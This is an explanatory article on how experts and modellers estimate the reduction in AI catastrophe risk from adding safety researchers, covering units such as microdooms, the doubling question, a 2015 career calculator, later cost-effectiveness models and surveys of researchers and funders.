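# Expert estimates of how much added researchers would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe

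## What is being estimated and why experts are asked

An estimate of risk reduction per researcher is a judgment about how much the probability of an AI catastrophe would fall if more people worked on preventing one. Funders use these estimates to decide how much to spend on AI safety, and individuals use them to decide whether to work in the field. The estimates come from asking people what they believe, because nobody can observe the effect.

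The catastrophe at the centre of the debate is loss of control over AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control when regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. The report found that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

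Existential risk is a broader term that also covers causes other than AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), defines an existential catastrophe as either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. A permanent world dictatorship could therefore count, even if everyone survived.

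AI safety researchers try to make such outcomes less likely. Many work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to use their capabilities in line with human intentions and values. Some examine a model's internal components for worrying behaviour, and others study how people can use some AI systems to oversee others.

Estimates of what added researchers achieve matter to funders, training programmes and people choosing careers. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It also funds biosecurity, so it has to weigh reductions in one kind of risk against reductions in another. Training programmes such as MATS, which gives new safety researchers mentors and a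 first project, need to know the value of an extra researcher to estimate their own impact. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* gives an estimate for people considering such a career, and an online calculator from 2015 served the same purpose.

### A difference between two probabilities

The quantity that all of them want is

risk reduction = P(catastrophe, with expected effort) − P(catastrophe, with expected effort plus added effort).

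The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if research effort goes as people currently expect. A respondent who gives only this probability has not estimated how much added researchers would reduce it, because someone can think catastrophe very likely and also think that more researchers would hardly help.

The added researchers must cause the difference in risk. The philosopher Toby Ord draws this distinction for climate change. Humanity lowered the risk of extreme warming by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Scientists also narrowed the plausible range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which made extreme warming look less probable, but they had only learned about a risk that was already there. Similarly, if an AI researcher discovered that models are easier to align than people feared, estimates of the risk would drop, but the discovery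 would count toward the quantity here only to the extent that it changed what happened.

The difference can also be negative. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, work he did some years before posting it, NunoSempere (2026) points out that people from the community worried about AI risk helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By drawing attention to how powerful AI might become, safety advocates may have sped up its development. Experts cannot report a negative estimate on an answer form that starts at zero.

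### What a respondent needs to know

The formula has no value until someone fills in the details, and respondents who fill them in differently are answering different questions.

The estimates depend on which catastrophe is meant. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the wording of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered. Thorstad counts only extinction in his models, partly for simplicity. A researcher whose work mainly prevents disempowerment would look valuable under the survey's definition and nearly useless under Thorstad's.

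They also need a time frame. Thorstad separates period risk, the chance of catastrophe within one period such as a century, from cumulative risk, the chance that it happens at least once over many periods. If the risk is *r* in every century, the cumulative risk over *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. Suppose *r* is 20% and a project lowers it by one percentage point, to 19%, in the present century only. The risk over five centuries then falls by only about 0.4 points, from 67.2% to 66.8%, because in many of the futures where the project prevents a catastrophe this century, a later one happens anyway. Respondents can read the time frame differently. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* records that when people on an effective altruism forum put prices on a small reduction in existential risk, most seemed to mean risk this century, but one gave a separate price for a reduction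 in the yearly risk, sustained for a century.

The baseline is a bigger problem. *Critical review of The Precipice* cites Ord's book as putting the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with about ten percentage points of that from unaligned AI. Ord had already allowed for substantial efforts to reduce the risks, and would have given higher figures if he had assumed that concern and resources would stay the same. Anyone who starts from his ten points should therefore count as "added" only researchers beyond the growth he expected. Measuring from a world with no safety work is no easier, because it's hard to say what "no safety effort" would look like. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, observed that climate modellers can describe a world without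 mitigation fairly clearly, whereas AI companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of building a product.

The estimate also depends on which researcher is added. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a simple model in which a tenth of the people in the field account for nine tenths of its effect. In that model the average person does about nine times as much good as the median person, so two respondents who agree about everything else will give very different numbers if one pictures a star and the other a typical recruit. The length of the researcher's career matters too, because twenty years of work does less than twenty times as much good as one year if the catastrophe, or the solution, arrives in five.

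Finally, the net effect of adding a researcher may be smaller than that researcher's direct contribution. The new recruit may have left another safety job, or may publish a result that someone else would have found six months later. A funder who sees one donor step in may spend its own money elsewhere. The question has to specify whether respondents should subtract these effects, but many questions don't.

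### Units, and one example worked through

People state a fall in risk either as an absolute reduction, measured in percentage points, or as a relative reduction, measured as a share of the baseline risk. Thorstad gives the example of "a 20% reduction in risk", which could mean a relative reduction from 10% to 8% or an absolute reduction from 30% to 10%.

The choice can reverse a comparison. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that moves some computing power from its customers to safety research. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, the shift brings it down to 51%. If it starts at 25%, the shift brings it down to 14%. The absolute reduction is larger in the high-risk case, at 24 points against 11, but the relative reduction is larger in the low-risk case, at 44% against 32%. (Gan's starting probabilities are assumptions built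 from risk judgments, and the added effort is computing power instead of people, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about researchers.)

Percentage points are awkward for measuring the small effects of individuals, so funders often use the basis point, which is 0.01%, or one chance in ten thousand. A microdoom is a hundredth of a basis point, or a one-in-a-million absolute reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. One percentage point is therefore 100 basis points or 10,000 microdooms. If the catastrophe is extinction, averting one microdoom saves, in expectation, about 8,000 of the roughly eight billion people alive today.

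Now suppose that the baseline risk is 20%, that 1,000 people work on safety, and that doubling the field to 2,000 would bring a relative reduction of 5%. Five percent of 20% is one percentage point, so the risk falls to 19%. One percentage point is 10,000 microdooms, and dividing by the 1,000 added people gives 10 microdooms each. Holding the relative reduction and the size of the field fixed, the result moves in proportion to the baseline:

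| Baseline risk | Risk after doubling | Absolute reduction | Per added person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5 points | 25 microdooms |
| 20% | 19% | 1 point | 10 microdooms |
| 2% | 1.9% | 0.1 points | 1 microdoom |

The figure of 10 microdooms is an average over everyone who joins while the field doubles. If each newcomer helps less than the one before, the marginal researcher, meaning the next person to join, would reduce risk by more than this average. The average effect of people already in the field is a third quantity, often much larger than the other two, because early researchers could choose the easiest problems.

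*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* shows how much the average effect of current researchers can differ from the effect of an added one. It first assumes that 350 current researchers together lower existential risk by ten percentage points, or 286 microdooms each. It separately assumes that expanding from 350 to 10,000 researchers would lower risk by another ten points at a constant rate, which makes each newcomer worth only about 10 microdooms. Both assumptions are guesses, but under them, using the average for current researchers as the value of a new hire would overstate that value by a factor of nearly thirty.

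### Why there are no outcome data

NunoSempere says that strategies for reducing existential risk can't be tested the way medical treatments are, by giving a treatment to one group, withholding it from another, and counting the deaths. Researchers can't start several copies of the world and try a different strategy in each, and if the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to record the result.

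Even the eventual outcome would reveal little about how much the added researchers reduced the risk. If AI turns out well, people still will not know how it would have gone without them.

Trials that measure intermediate outcomes are more realistic. NunoSempere suggests comparing applicants who barely got into a fellowship with those who barely missed, to see whether the programme changed what they went on to do. This could show that a programme produces researchers, but not how much risk those researchers remove, which is the step in doubt.

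Past harms don't help much in estimating the risk either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused, as analysts have done with terrorist attacks, but concludes there are too few to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe present systems, while the worry is about future ones. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids, where astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use well-understood physics to extrapolate to the frequency of large ones.

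That leaves judgment, which one would normally check against a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor show why this fails for rare events. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and a rival who is equally good except for never giving a probability below 1%. An examiner would need around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of telling from their scores which forecaster is better. Since 1% is 10,000 microdooms, a forecaster could be badly wrong about the effect of a single researcher without the scores revealing it.

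To estimate how much added researchers would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe, people use elicitation, a planned procedure for getting respondents to state their beliefs as numbers. Experts are the obvious people to ask because they know what the research consists of and where it is stuck. But nothing in the record so far establishes that this knowledge makes them good at estimating the research's effect on the probability of catastrophe.

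### Whether to produce the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that without comparable past events or a trustworthy theory, forecasters are reporting a feeling as a number, which listeners then trust more than they would the feeling. They read the reasons participants gave in a large 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. Their objection applies more strongly to estimates of how much each added researcher would reduce the risk, because a respondent has to guess two such probabilities and the answer is the small difference between them.

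In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that everyone, including the critics, already relies on estimates. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase x-risk", and asks by how much. Words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Governments must also divide resources among asteroids, climate change and AI, whether or not anyone writes the probabilities down.

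The reply is strongest for funders. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* asks what effective altruists should pay to remove one basis point of existential risk, because that price would settle other choices. If the whole risk from asteroids this century is one in a million, for example, removing all of it is worth at most a hundredth of the price. Given a price, a funding decision also implies an estimate of how much risk the work removes. One respondent's rough answer was $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, which makes a microdoom worth $1 million at the lower figure. A funder who then pays $150,000 for a year of someone's research is acting as if that year averts at least 0.15 microdooms, and one who declines solely because the price is too high is acting as if it averts less.

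But an implied number is only what a funder would have to believe, not a reason to believe it. NunoSempere guesses that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2% and that it has between 300 and 10,000 members, with careers so far averaging three to seven years. Combining the extremes gives a range of 0.01 to 67 microdooms per person. At the price above, a researcher paid $150,000 a year for five years would need to avert 0.75 microdooms to justify the salary, which is well within that range.

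Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy, where a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. They allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A foundation choosing between grants, or a graduate choosing between jobs, coerces nobody and can act on a weak estimate if it is the best one available. Careful elicitation leaves the estimate weak, but the alternative is usually the same guess made with less thought.

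## The doubling question and the numbers it has produced

The doubling question asks what share of AI catastrophes a doubling of total safety research effort would avert. Few people have any intuition about the effect of one researcher among a thousand, but they may have one about a change this large. The answer is a relative reduction, which has to be multiplied by the baseline risk to get the absolute reduction.

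### Why a doubling

The reasoning comes from *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), which addressed a different question. Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wanted to know whether safety researchers should prepare for AI that arrives within two decades or in the five decades after that. To compare the two, he needed to know how quickly extra work loses its value. He argued that because nobody knew how hard the problem was, people should expect the chance of success to rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent.

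Suppose that a problem is equally likely to need 10 to 100 years of a researcher's time, 100 to 1,000 years, or 1,000 to 10,000 years. Going from 100 years of work to 1,000 adds as much to the chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step takes ten times as much work. If the odds are also spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each band, every doubling in this range adds the same amount. This assumption, called logarithmic returns, makes a doubling a convenient unit because its value doesn't depend on how big the field already is.

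The same assumption shows what an answer to the doubling question implies, although Cotton-Barratt did not use it this way. Consider only the futures in which the expected effort falls short and catastrophe follows. If the effort needed to prevent catastrophe is between one and a thousand times the expected amount, with equal odds for each order of magnitude, doubling the effort averts about 10% of those catastrophes. If it could be up to a million times as much, doubling averts about 5%. One way to reach 1% is to suppose that even a thousandfold increase in research would prevent catastrophe in only a tenth of those futures. Someone might believe this if they think the main danger is companies ignoring existing safety methods.

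Cotton-Barratt warned that his conclusions leaned heavily on logarithmic returns and could change a good deal if returns diminished at some other rate.

### The 2015 calculator

Cotton-Barratt and a colleague later extended this method to one person's career in an interactive tool, which the Global Priorities Project, a group he also belonged to, put on its website in August 2015. Their forum post *How much does work in AI safety help the world* introduced the tool as a back-of-the-envelope way to estimate the probability that joining the field would avert an existential catastrophe.

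The user first estimated the baseline risk, meaning the existential risk from "highly capable AI systems" after allowing for all the safety work that people will do. A user who ignored that work would credit the new researcher with preventing catastrophes that others would have prevented anyway.

The next input was the size of the safety research community by the time those systems exist. The tool used the eventual size instead of the present one because a newcomer's share of the total effort depends on how many people end up contributing.

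The user then estimated how many researchers the eventual community would gain for each person who joined now. The number is one if the newcomer simply adds to the total, higher if the newcomer attracts or trains others, and lower if the newcomer takes a place someone else would have filled.

The last input was the answer to the doubling question, which was what percentage of the bad scenarios would be averted by doubling the number of researchers. The tool could then divide that effect by the number of people added to get the effect of one entrant. Of the four inputs, only the answer to the doubling question measures what the research accomplishes.

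The tool's makers thought these quantities were more approachable than the original one, and they expected the result to be "within a few orders of magnitude of correct". If "a few" means two, a result of 10 microdooms could mean anything from 0.1 to 1,000. That range is close to useless for a funder, because at $1 million per microdoom, a researcher's career could be worth anywhere from $100,000 to $1 billion.

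They had an easier test in mind, though. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, and together they may have a large influence over the future. Someone whose estimate is much lower than one in ten billion could therefore probably find a better use for their share of that influence. One in ten billion is a ten-thousandth of a microdoom. A result of 10 microdooms is 100,000 times that threshold, so it would pass even if the estimate were a thousand times too high. The test can only rule careers out, so it can't settle a choice between AI safety and biosecurity if both pass easily.

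One reader replied that the tool had only moved their confusion from the chance that joining the field would avert a catastrophe to the total risk from AI and the share of bad scenarios that a doubling would avert. Someone in the thread answered that these were still hard to estimate, but that it was much easier to intuit a reasonable range for them. The reader then agreed that the framework was a meaningful simplification, but doubted their own ability to fill in the numbers.

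Both had a point. Splitting the problem up shows where people disagree and reminds them that the field will grow. But finding it easier to name a range is not evidence that the range is right. One commenter asked for other people's estimates and reasoning, but nobody in the discussion gave a number.

### The elicitation that Cotton-Barratt planned

Cotton-Barratt had already collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for his article on timing. Eight estimated how likely early AI was compared with late AI, after a discussion. He also had five estimates for each of three other quantities, which people gave without discussion. One was how many times more work the safety problem would receive in total if AI came late, and the answers were 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30.

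The answers varied enough to reverse Cotton-Barratt's result. With the median answer of 10 and medians for everything else, extra work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI. Replacing the 10 with 1.4 makes work on late AI about twice as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might change the conclusion, and he suggested putting more effort into estimating the parameters, none of which corresponded to the doubling question.

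Cotton-Barratt's project to do this properly was one of 37 funded by the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. According to the institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, which reproduces the project's abstract, the recommended amount was $119,670 and the aim was to model the marginal cost-effectiveness of extra resources in AI safety. He planned to take the likely arrival dates of AI from existing work, study old predictions to learn how badly people prepare for distant problems, get further parameters from expert elicitation, and combine everything into one joint probability distribution. The abstract doesn't list which parameters he would ask experts about, but the value of a doubling would have been an obvious candidate, since the model had to allow for diminishing returns.

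*AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) describes a one-day workshop in Oxford in June 2016, where Cotton-Barratt presented new ideas and some informal models of which parameters were likely to be crucial. His colleague Max Dalton had built a mathematical model of how money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. Cotton-Barratt was still restructuring his own model, which he now thought should separate futures in which a single actor with AI gains a decisive advantage from futures in which nobody does.

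Kumar reports no numbers elicited from experts. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists no publications from this grant, and neither does the funder's page for the project. If Cotton-Barratt did put his questions to experts, their answers are not in any of these sources.

### How the question got a published number

Users of the calculator supplied the doubling figure themselves. The first group to build the calculator into a larger model was the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which in 2017 estimated the value of donating to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California. The group kept the step that estimates the risk reduction per added researcher and divided the result by the cost of a researcher. A forum thread called *Quant model for AI safety donations* gives the group's figure for that cost as $1.8 million for a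 whole career.

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) examined whether a dollar would do more for humanity's long-term future if spent on AI safety or on resilient foods, such as mushrooms, that people could still produce if smoke from a nuclear war blocked out the sun. For AI safety, they adapted the Oxford model, which drew on work by Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, because they considered it the only credible public model of how AI safety work affects the far future.

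| Input | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the safety community when risky systems arrive | 90 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Researchers the eventual community gains from one entrant now | 0.75 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Share of bad scenarios that a doubling of all safety work averts | 0.1% | 10% | 3% |
| Cost of one researcher's career | $3 million | $10 million | $6 million |

Denkenberger and colleagues used a lognormal distribution for this input, and its long tail of high values pulls the mean, 3%, well above the median. The median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, or 1%. Half of the values drawn in the model were therefore below 1%, so quoting 3% as the paper's typical estimate for a doubling overstates it threefold. The mean is still the right figure for calculating an expected value, but much of it comes from the upper tail, which depends on how confident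 the modellers were that the figure could not be much above 10%.

They gave no source for the range, which was a modeller's judgment whether they made it themselves or took it from the original Oxford model. They marked several other values, including the baseline risk and the cost of a researcher, as higher than in that model but did not mark the doubling figure, which suggests that they carried it over.

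The paper includes a survey, but the AI figures did not come from it, though the abstract could easily give that impression. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, an organisation that researches resilient foods, sent the survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophic risks. Eight answered, two of whom had co-written the paper. They estimated how much certain catastrophes would damage the long-term future, how far the organisation's work had already reduced that damage, and how much more $100 million would reduce it. On average, they thought that spending about $100 million would remove 30% of the long-term loss from a full-scale nuclear war.

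That last question is close to the doubling question, since it asks what share of a loss a given amount of extra work would remove. So the team asked outsiders how well work in its own field would succeed, but relied on modellers for AI safety. Sandberg also supplied his own inputs for a separate version of the food model, and the two versions sometimes differed greatly. Survey respondents thought that a 10% shortfall in global agriculture would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 13%, while Sandberg's mean estimate was 0.03%. Both versions used the same AI inputs, so the paper doesn't show how much a second opinion on the doubling figure would have differed.

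In the paper's model, the value of AI safety work rises in proportion to the doubling figure. Sandberg's version found the last dollar of a programme of about $100 million for resilient foods to be three times as cost-effective as a dollar for AI safety, so the two would be equal if a doubling averted 9% of AI catastrophes on average instead of 3%. The first dollar spent on resilient foods was about a hundred times as cost-effective as a dollar for AI safety. No doubling figure could reverse that result by itself, because a doubling can't avert more than 100% of catastrophes.

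### Later versions

*Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* took a 10% chance that the whole alignment community averts disaster and divided it by the number of people in the field, which gives the average effect per person. A reader pointed out that this was a mistake, because 500 people seem to have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have, and proposed assuming "an x% reduction of risk per doubling over some range" instead. The reader meant doublings of the cumulative effort so far, adjusted for quality.

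The words "over some range" matter because a fixed percentage per doubling also implies how high the risk was when the field was smaller. Suppose the field has 1,000 people, about ten doublings from one person, and the risk is 20%. If each doubling removes 10% of the remaining risk, the risk with a single researcher would have been 57%. At 3% per doubling it would have been 27%, and at 0.1% barely higher than it is now. Someone who answers 10% but does not believe that the existing field has cut the risk by nearly two thirds must either lower the answer or explain why doublings have become more valuable as the field has grown.

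In 2026 someone choosing between AI safety and entrepreneurship posted a career calculator that assumed safety work reduces risk by 7% for each doubling of staff. Its best-documented error was in a different input, a risk figure of 0.75% that the author had credited to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. When a reader questioned the figure in May 2026, the author could not say where it had come from. The author had used the AI model Claude to find sources and had probably not checked this one. Using Samotsvety's real estimates made AI safety work look more valuable.

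The author also advised people to act on a comparison between careers only if one came out about five times better than the other. That margin is small given how uncertain the inputs are, since Denkenberger and colleagues' range for the doubling figure alone spans a factor of a hundred.

None of these works reports a survey that asked a defined sample of experts the doubling question. The published figures are modellers' judgments, and they aren't independent. The 2022 model derives from Cotton-Barratt's method through the Oxford group, and Cotton-Barratt thanked Sandberg, the 2022 paper's second author, in 2015 for comments, conversation or parameter estimates. Two figures from these related models may therefore agree only because one modeller had seen the other's number and anchored on it.

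### What "doubling" leaves open

Even a good sample of experts would have trouble with the wording, which people have already read in different ways. In the discussion of the 2015 calculator, one reader thought the question meant doubling the safety community, and another thought it meant doubling the safety effort. Denkenberger and colleagues asked about "the total amount of work that would be done".

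The largest gap is between doubling today's field and doubling all the work anyone will do before risky systems arrive. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety now and 10,000 will when those systems arrive. Doubling today's field adds 1,000 people, a tenth of the eventual community, while doubling the eventual community adds 10,000. Under logarithmic returns, a respondent who thinks the larger change would avert 5% of catastrophes should say about 0.7% for the smaller one. Two experts with identical beliefs could therefore give answers that differ sevenfold because they interpreted the question differently.

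The gap closes if growth compounds. In one of his 2015 models, Cotton-Barratt assumed that a field 1% ahead today stays 1% ahead, because existing researchers attract new ones. Doubling all the work done so far then doubles all the work to come. He called the assumption probably unrealistic and used it to mark one extreme. At the other extreme, extra work now has no effect on later work. Respondents will have their own views on where the truth lies between the two, and their answers to a question about "doubling the field" will reflect those views without stating them. The calculator's separate input for the effect of one entrant was meant to keep those views out, but this works only if respondents understand that the doubling refers to the eventual total.

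Doubling the number of researchers also might not double the field's output. The 2022 model ignores changes in researcher quality, but a field that doubled quickly might have to hire people it would earlier have rejected, and output would then less than double. The reader who suggested adjusting effort for quality avoided this problem, but respondents would have to imagine a unit that nobody measures. Tools that do part of the research widen the gap. If AI systems did half of the research, doubling the number of human researchers without using more AI would raise total output by only 50%.

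The effect of a doubling also depends on what the added people would work on. Putting them where they were most needed should avert more risk than expanding every kind of research in proportion. Kumar cites an analysis by Cotton-Barratt's colleague Seb Farquhar, who found that strategy, outreach and policy work had not kept up with the growth of AI safety research as a whole. A respondent who agreed might give a low figure for a proportional doubling and a much higher one for a doubling directed at those areas.

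Timing matters as well. One commenter on the 2015 calculator argued that work done now is worth the most per person and that the number of researchers near the end may mean little, because some research has to happen in sequence and adding people late can't speed it up. Someone replied that the resulting error was less than an order of magnitude, since a field that ends up larger will usually have been larger along the way, but conceded that the tool ignored early researchers' chance to steer the whole field. Cotton-Barratt had pointed to an opposite effect, which he called nearsightedness. People have a better idea of what will be useful when a problem is close, so some early work is wasted.

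An instant doubling and a gradual one can thus have quite different effects even if they add the same number of working years. If catastrophe could come soon, doubling the total amount of work may also require implausibly fast growth. If half of all the work that will ever count is already done, doubling the total means doing three times as much as planned in the remaining time. A respondent who finds that impossible may give an estimate for a smaller increase without saying so.

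## Other ways to ask about the value of more research

Someone who can't estimate what share of catastrophes doubling the number of researchers would avert may find another question easier. Researchers and funders have asked four: how much risk an ideal research effort would remove, how many dollars to trade for a small fall in risk, how much money would make up for losing a colleague, and how much more valuable one piece of research is than another. Converting any of the answers into a risk reduction per researcher requires at least one more estimate.

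| What respondents state | What the conversion also needs |
|---|---|
| Risk that an ideal effort would remove | The amount of research people will do anyway, and how fast returns diminish |
| Dollars for a 0.01% fall in risk | The cost of a researcher, and whether the dollars stand for cost or for worth |
| Dollars for one colleague | How much risk the same dollars would remove elsewhere |
| Ratio between two pieces of research | The risk reduction from at least one of them |

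Only the second form makes respondents think about a tiny probability.

### The gap from an ideal effort

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*).

Bensinger asked respondents how likely it is that the value of the future will be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did too little technical safety research. He defined "too little" by comparison with a hypothetical world where ten thousand top researchers work together on safety for what feels to them like 200 years. They do this well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They have the time because they are software copies of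 human brains, and respondents were to assume that this technology changes nothing else.

His intentions question asked how likely AI systems are to cause the same loss by not doing what the people deploying them wanted. He included both questions because someone might expect much of this risk to remain even after the ideal effort.

The median answer was 20% to the research question and 30% to the intentions question, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers varied widely. Of the 43 people who gave a single number for the research question, 16 said 10% or less and 11 said 50% or more, and the answers ranged from 1.9% to 98%. The five who named MIRI as their employer answered between 26% and 98%, and the six from OpenAI between 1.9% and 25%. Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a similar risk above 10%. In the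 survey, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organisations did.

An answer to the research question is the difference between two probabilities, one for the expected effort and one for an enormous effort. It is therefore an upper limit on how much risk research can remove. Someone who answers 20% believes that the ideal effort would remove 20 percentage points of risk, and a smaller expansion should not remove more than that. The limit can be far below the baseline risk. One respondent answered 90% to the intentions question but only 20% to the research question, on the grounds that enough technical research is necessary but not sufficient. People who think AI is safe and people who think disaster is unavoidable would both answer close to zero, and both should see little point in hiring another technical researcher.

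The ceiling can be converted into a risk reduction per doubling. Ten thousand people working for 200 years do 2 million researcher-years of work. If the field has done 15,000 researcher-years so far, the ideal effort is about 133 times as large, or roughly seven doublings. If returns are also logarithmic, an answer of 20% implies 20 ÷ 7, or just under 3 percentage points per doubling.

A reduction of 3 points is nearly 10% of the 30% median for the intentions question, which puts it at the top of the 0.1% to 10% range that Denkenberger and colleagues used for a doubling. The comparison is loose, because the intentions question doesn't cover every kind of AI catastrophe and the two medians may not come from the same people. Still, Bensinger's respondents seem to have expected considerably more from research than the modellers did.

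The estimate per doubling is much less certain than the 20-point ceiling. If people will do 100,000 researcher-years of work before AGI arrives, the ideal effort is only about 4.3 doublings away, and each is worth 4.6 points. If one of the ideal researchers does as much as ten ordinary ones, there are more than ten doublings between 15,000 researcher-years and the ideal, each worth under 2 points. And if returns diminish faster than logarithmically, the next doubling alone could be worth most of the 20 points. The survey has no question about any level of effort between the expected and the ideal, so its results can't show which of these cases is right.

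Respondents also pictured different ideal worlds. A safety researcher at OpenAI answered 15%, imagining that the ten thousand researchers would hand a blueprint to whoever was building AGI, who might ignore it. The answer would have been about 30% if the ten thousand were building the system themselves. Another respondent counted cases where good research exists but developers don't apply it. A third imagined alignment research going "much better" rather than ideally. A fourth pointed out that a civilisation willing to wait for so much research would have given up most of the competitive pressure that makes AI dangerous, so some of the benefit credited to the research would come from the willingness to wait.

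Many respondents said that their numbers were unstable. One had spent about three minutes on the question, and another wrote that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could move the answer by tens of percentage points, which is as large as the median answer. Bensinger avoided tiny probabilities by asking about a huge effort, but this required people to judge a world very different from any they know.

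### Dollars for a basis point

The 2021 forum question was how much effective altruists should pay to remove 0.01% of existential risk, or one basis point. Answers ranged from $25 million to $100 trillion, partly because people answered two different questions.

| How the respondent got there | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|
| Asked what sum they would take away from existing work in exchange | $25–50 million |
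| Assumed that grants for the long-term future do 10–100 times as much good as global health grants | $34–340 million |
| Guessed how much risk would rise if the movement lost $2 billion | $154 million |
| Gut feeling | $1 billion |
| Valued the lives of people alive now at $5,000 each | $3.5 billion |
| Valued future people too, discounting by 3–5% a year | $70–333 billion |
| Did the same, discounting by 0.01% a year | $100 trillion |

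The answers up to $1 billion are mostly guesses about what funders would have to spend to reduce the risk by a basis point, or what else they could do with the money. The larger answers are estimates of what that reduction is worth. At $5,000 a life, for example, a 0.01% chance of saving seven billion people is worth $3.5 billion.

A funder needs to know both what a basis point is worth and what it costs, but should decide how much to pay based on the cost. Suppose a basis point is worth $3.5 billion, and one project offers one for $2 billion while another offers one for $100 million. A funder with a limited budget should refuse the first project, even though its price is below what the basis point is worth, and buy from the second for as long as it can. One commenter made this argument in the thread, and the person who had asked the question confirmed that they meant willingness to spend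 at the current margin. A charity evaluator nevertheless pooled answers of both kinds and adopted the median, about $1 billion, as a tentative threshold.

The cost answers also depended on how respondents framed the question. One first asked what sum they would feel comfortable saying could buy a basis point, and settled on $50 million of well-directed spending. They then imagined taking money from existing safety work to gain one basis point, felt reluctant, and halved the figure.

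A cost per basis point of risk reduction implies how much a researcher must reduce risk to be worth their salary. At the $150,000 a year in the earlier example, a researcher would have to reduce risk by 0.6 microdooms a year if the cost is $25 million per basis point, but only 0.015 if it is $1 billion. An estimate of what reducing risk is worth can't be converted into an estimate of how much researchers reduce it, because it would be the same if all their work were useless.

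Asking how much to pay for a reduction in risk still requires estimating a small probability. Another reader asked whether funders should also pay $100,000 for a reduction of 0.00001%, which is a tenth of a microdoom and the same price per unit as $100 million for a basis point. The person who had posed the original question agreed in principle but didn't know how anyone could get a robust estimate that low. But many researchers cost more than $100,000 a year, so deciding whether to fund one person means estimating an effect of roughly this size.

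### The price of a colleague

Managers know much more about hiring than about existential risk, so the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how much money would compensate them if a typical recent hire left and did not work for anyone for three years. Its *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) gives a median of $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. Its *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports that the medians rose to $450,000 and $3 million. The middle 80% of the 2018 answers ran from $60,000 to $3.2 million for junior hires and from $380,000 to $20 million for senior ones.

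Most of these hires were not AI safety researchers. In the 2018 survey, 18 people separately estimated how much Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, should pay to add one person to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median answer was $2.5 million, and the middle 80% ran from $350,000 to $8.2 million.

If a respondent is indifferent between a researcher and $2.5 million, the researcher averts as much risk as the money would elsewhere. Converting this to microdooms requires the cost of reducing risk by one basis point. If that cost is $100 million, $2.5 million buys 2.5 microdooms of risk reduction. It buys 10 at the thread's lower figure of $25 million, and 0.25 at $1 billion. These would be totals for a career, since the question was about adding someone who would otherwise not be in the community.

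But respondents didn't agree on what the funder would otherwise do with the money. 80,000 Hours suggested that some assumed the funder would cut that year's spending on long-term risks, while others may have assumed it would give up its last and least valuable grant, perhaps for global health thirty years later. Someone who assumed the second would name a far higher price for the same researcher.

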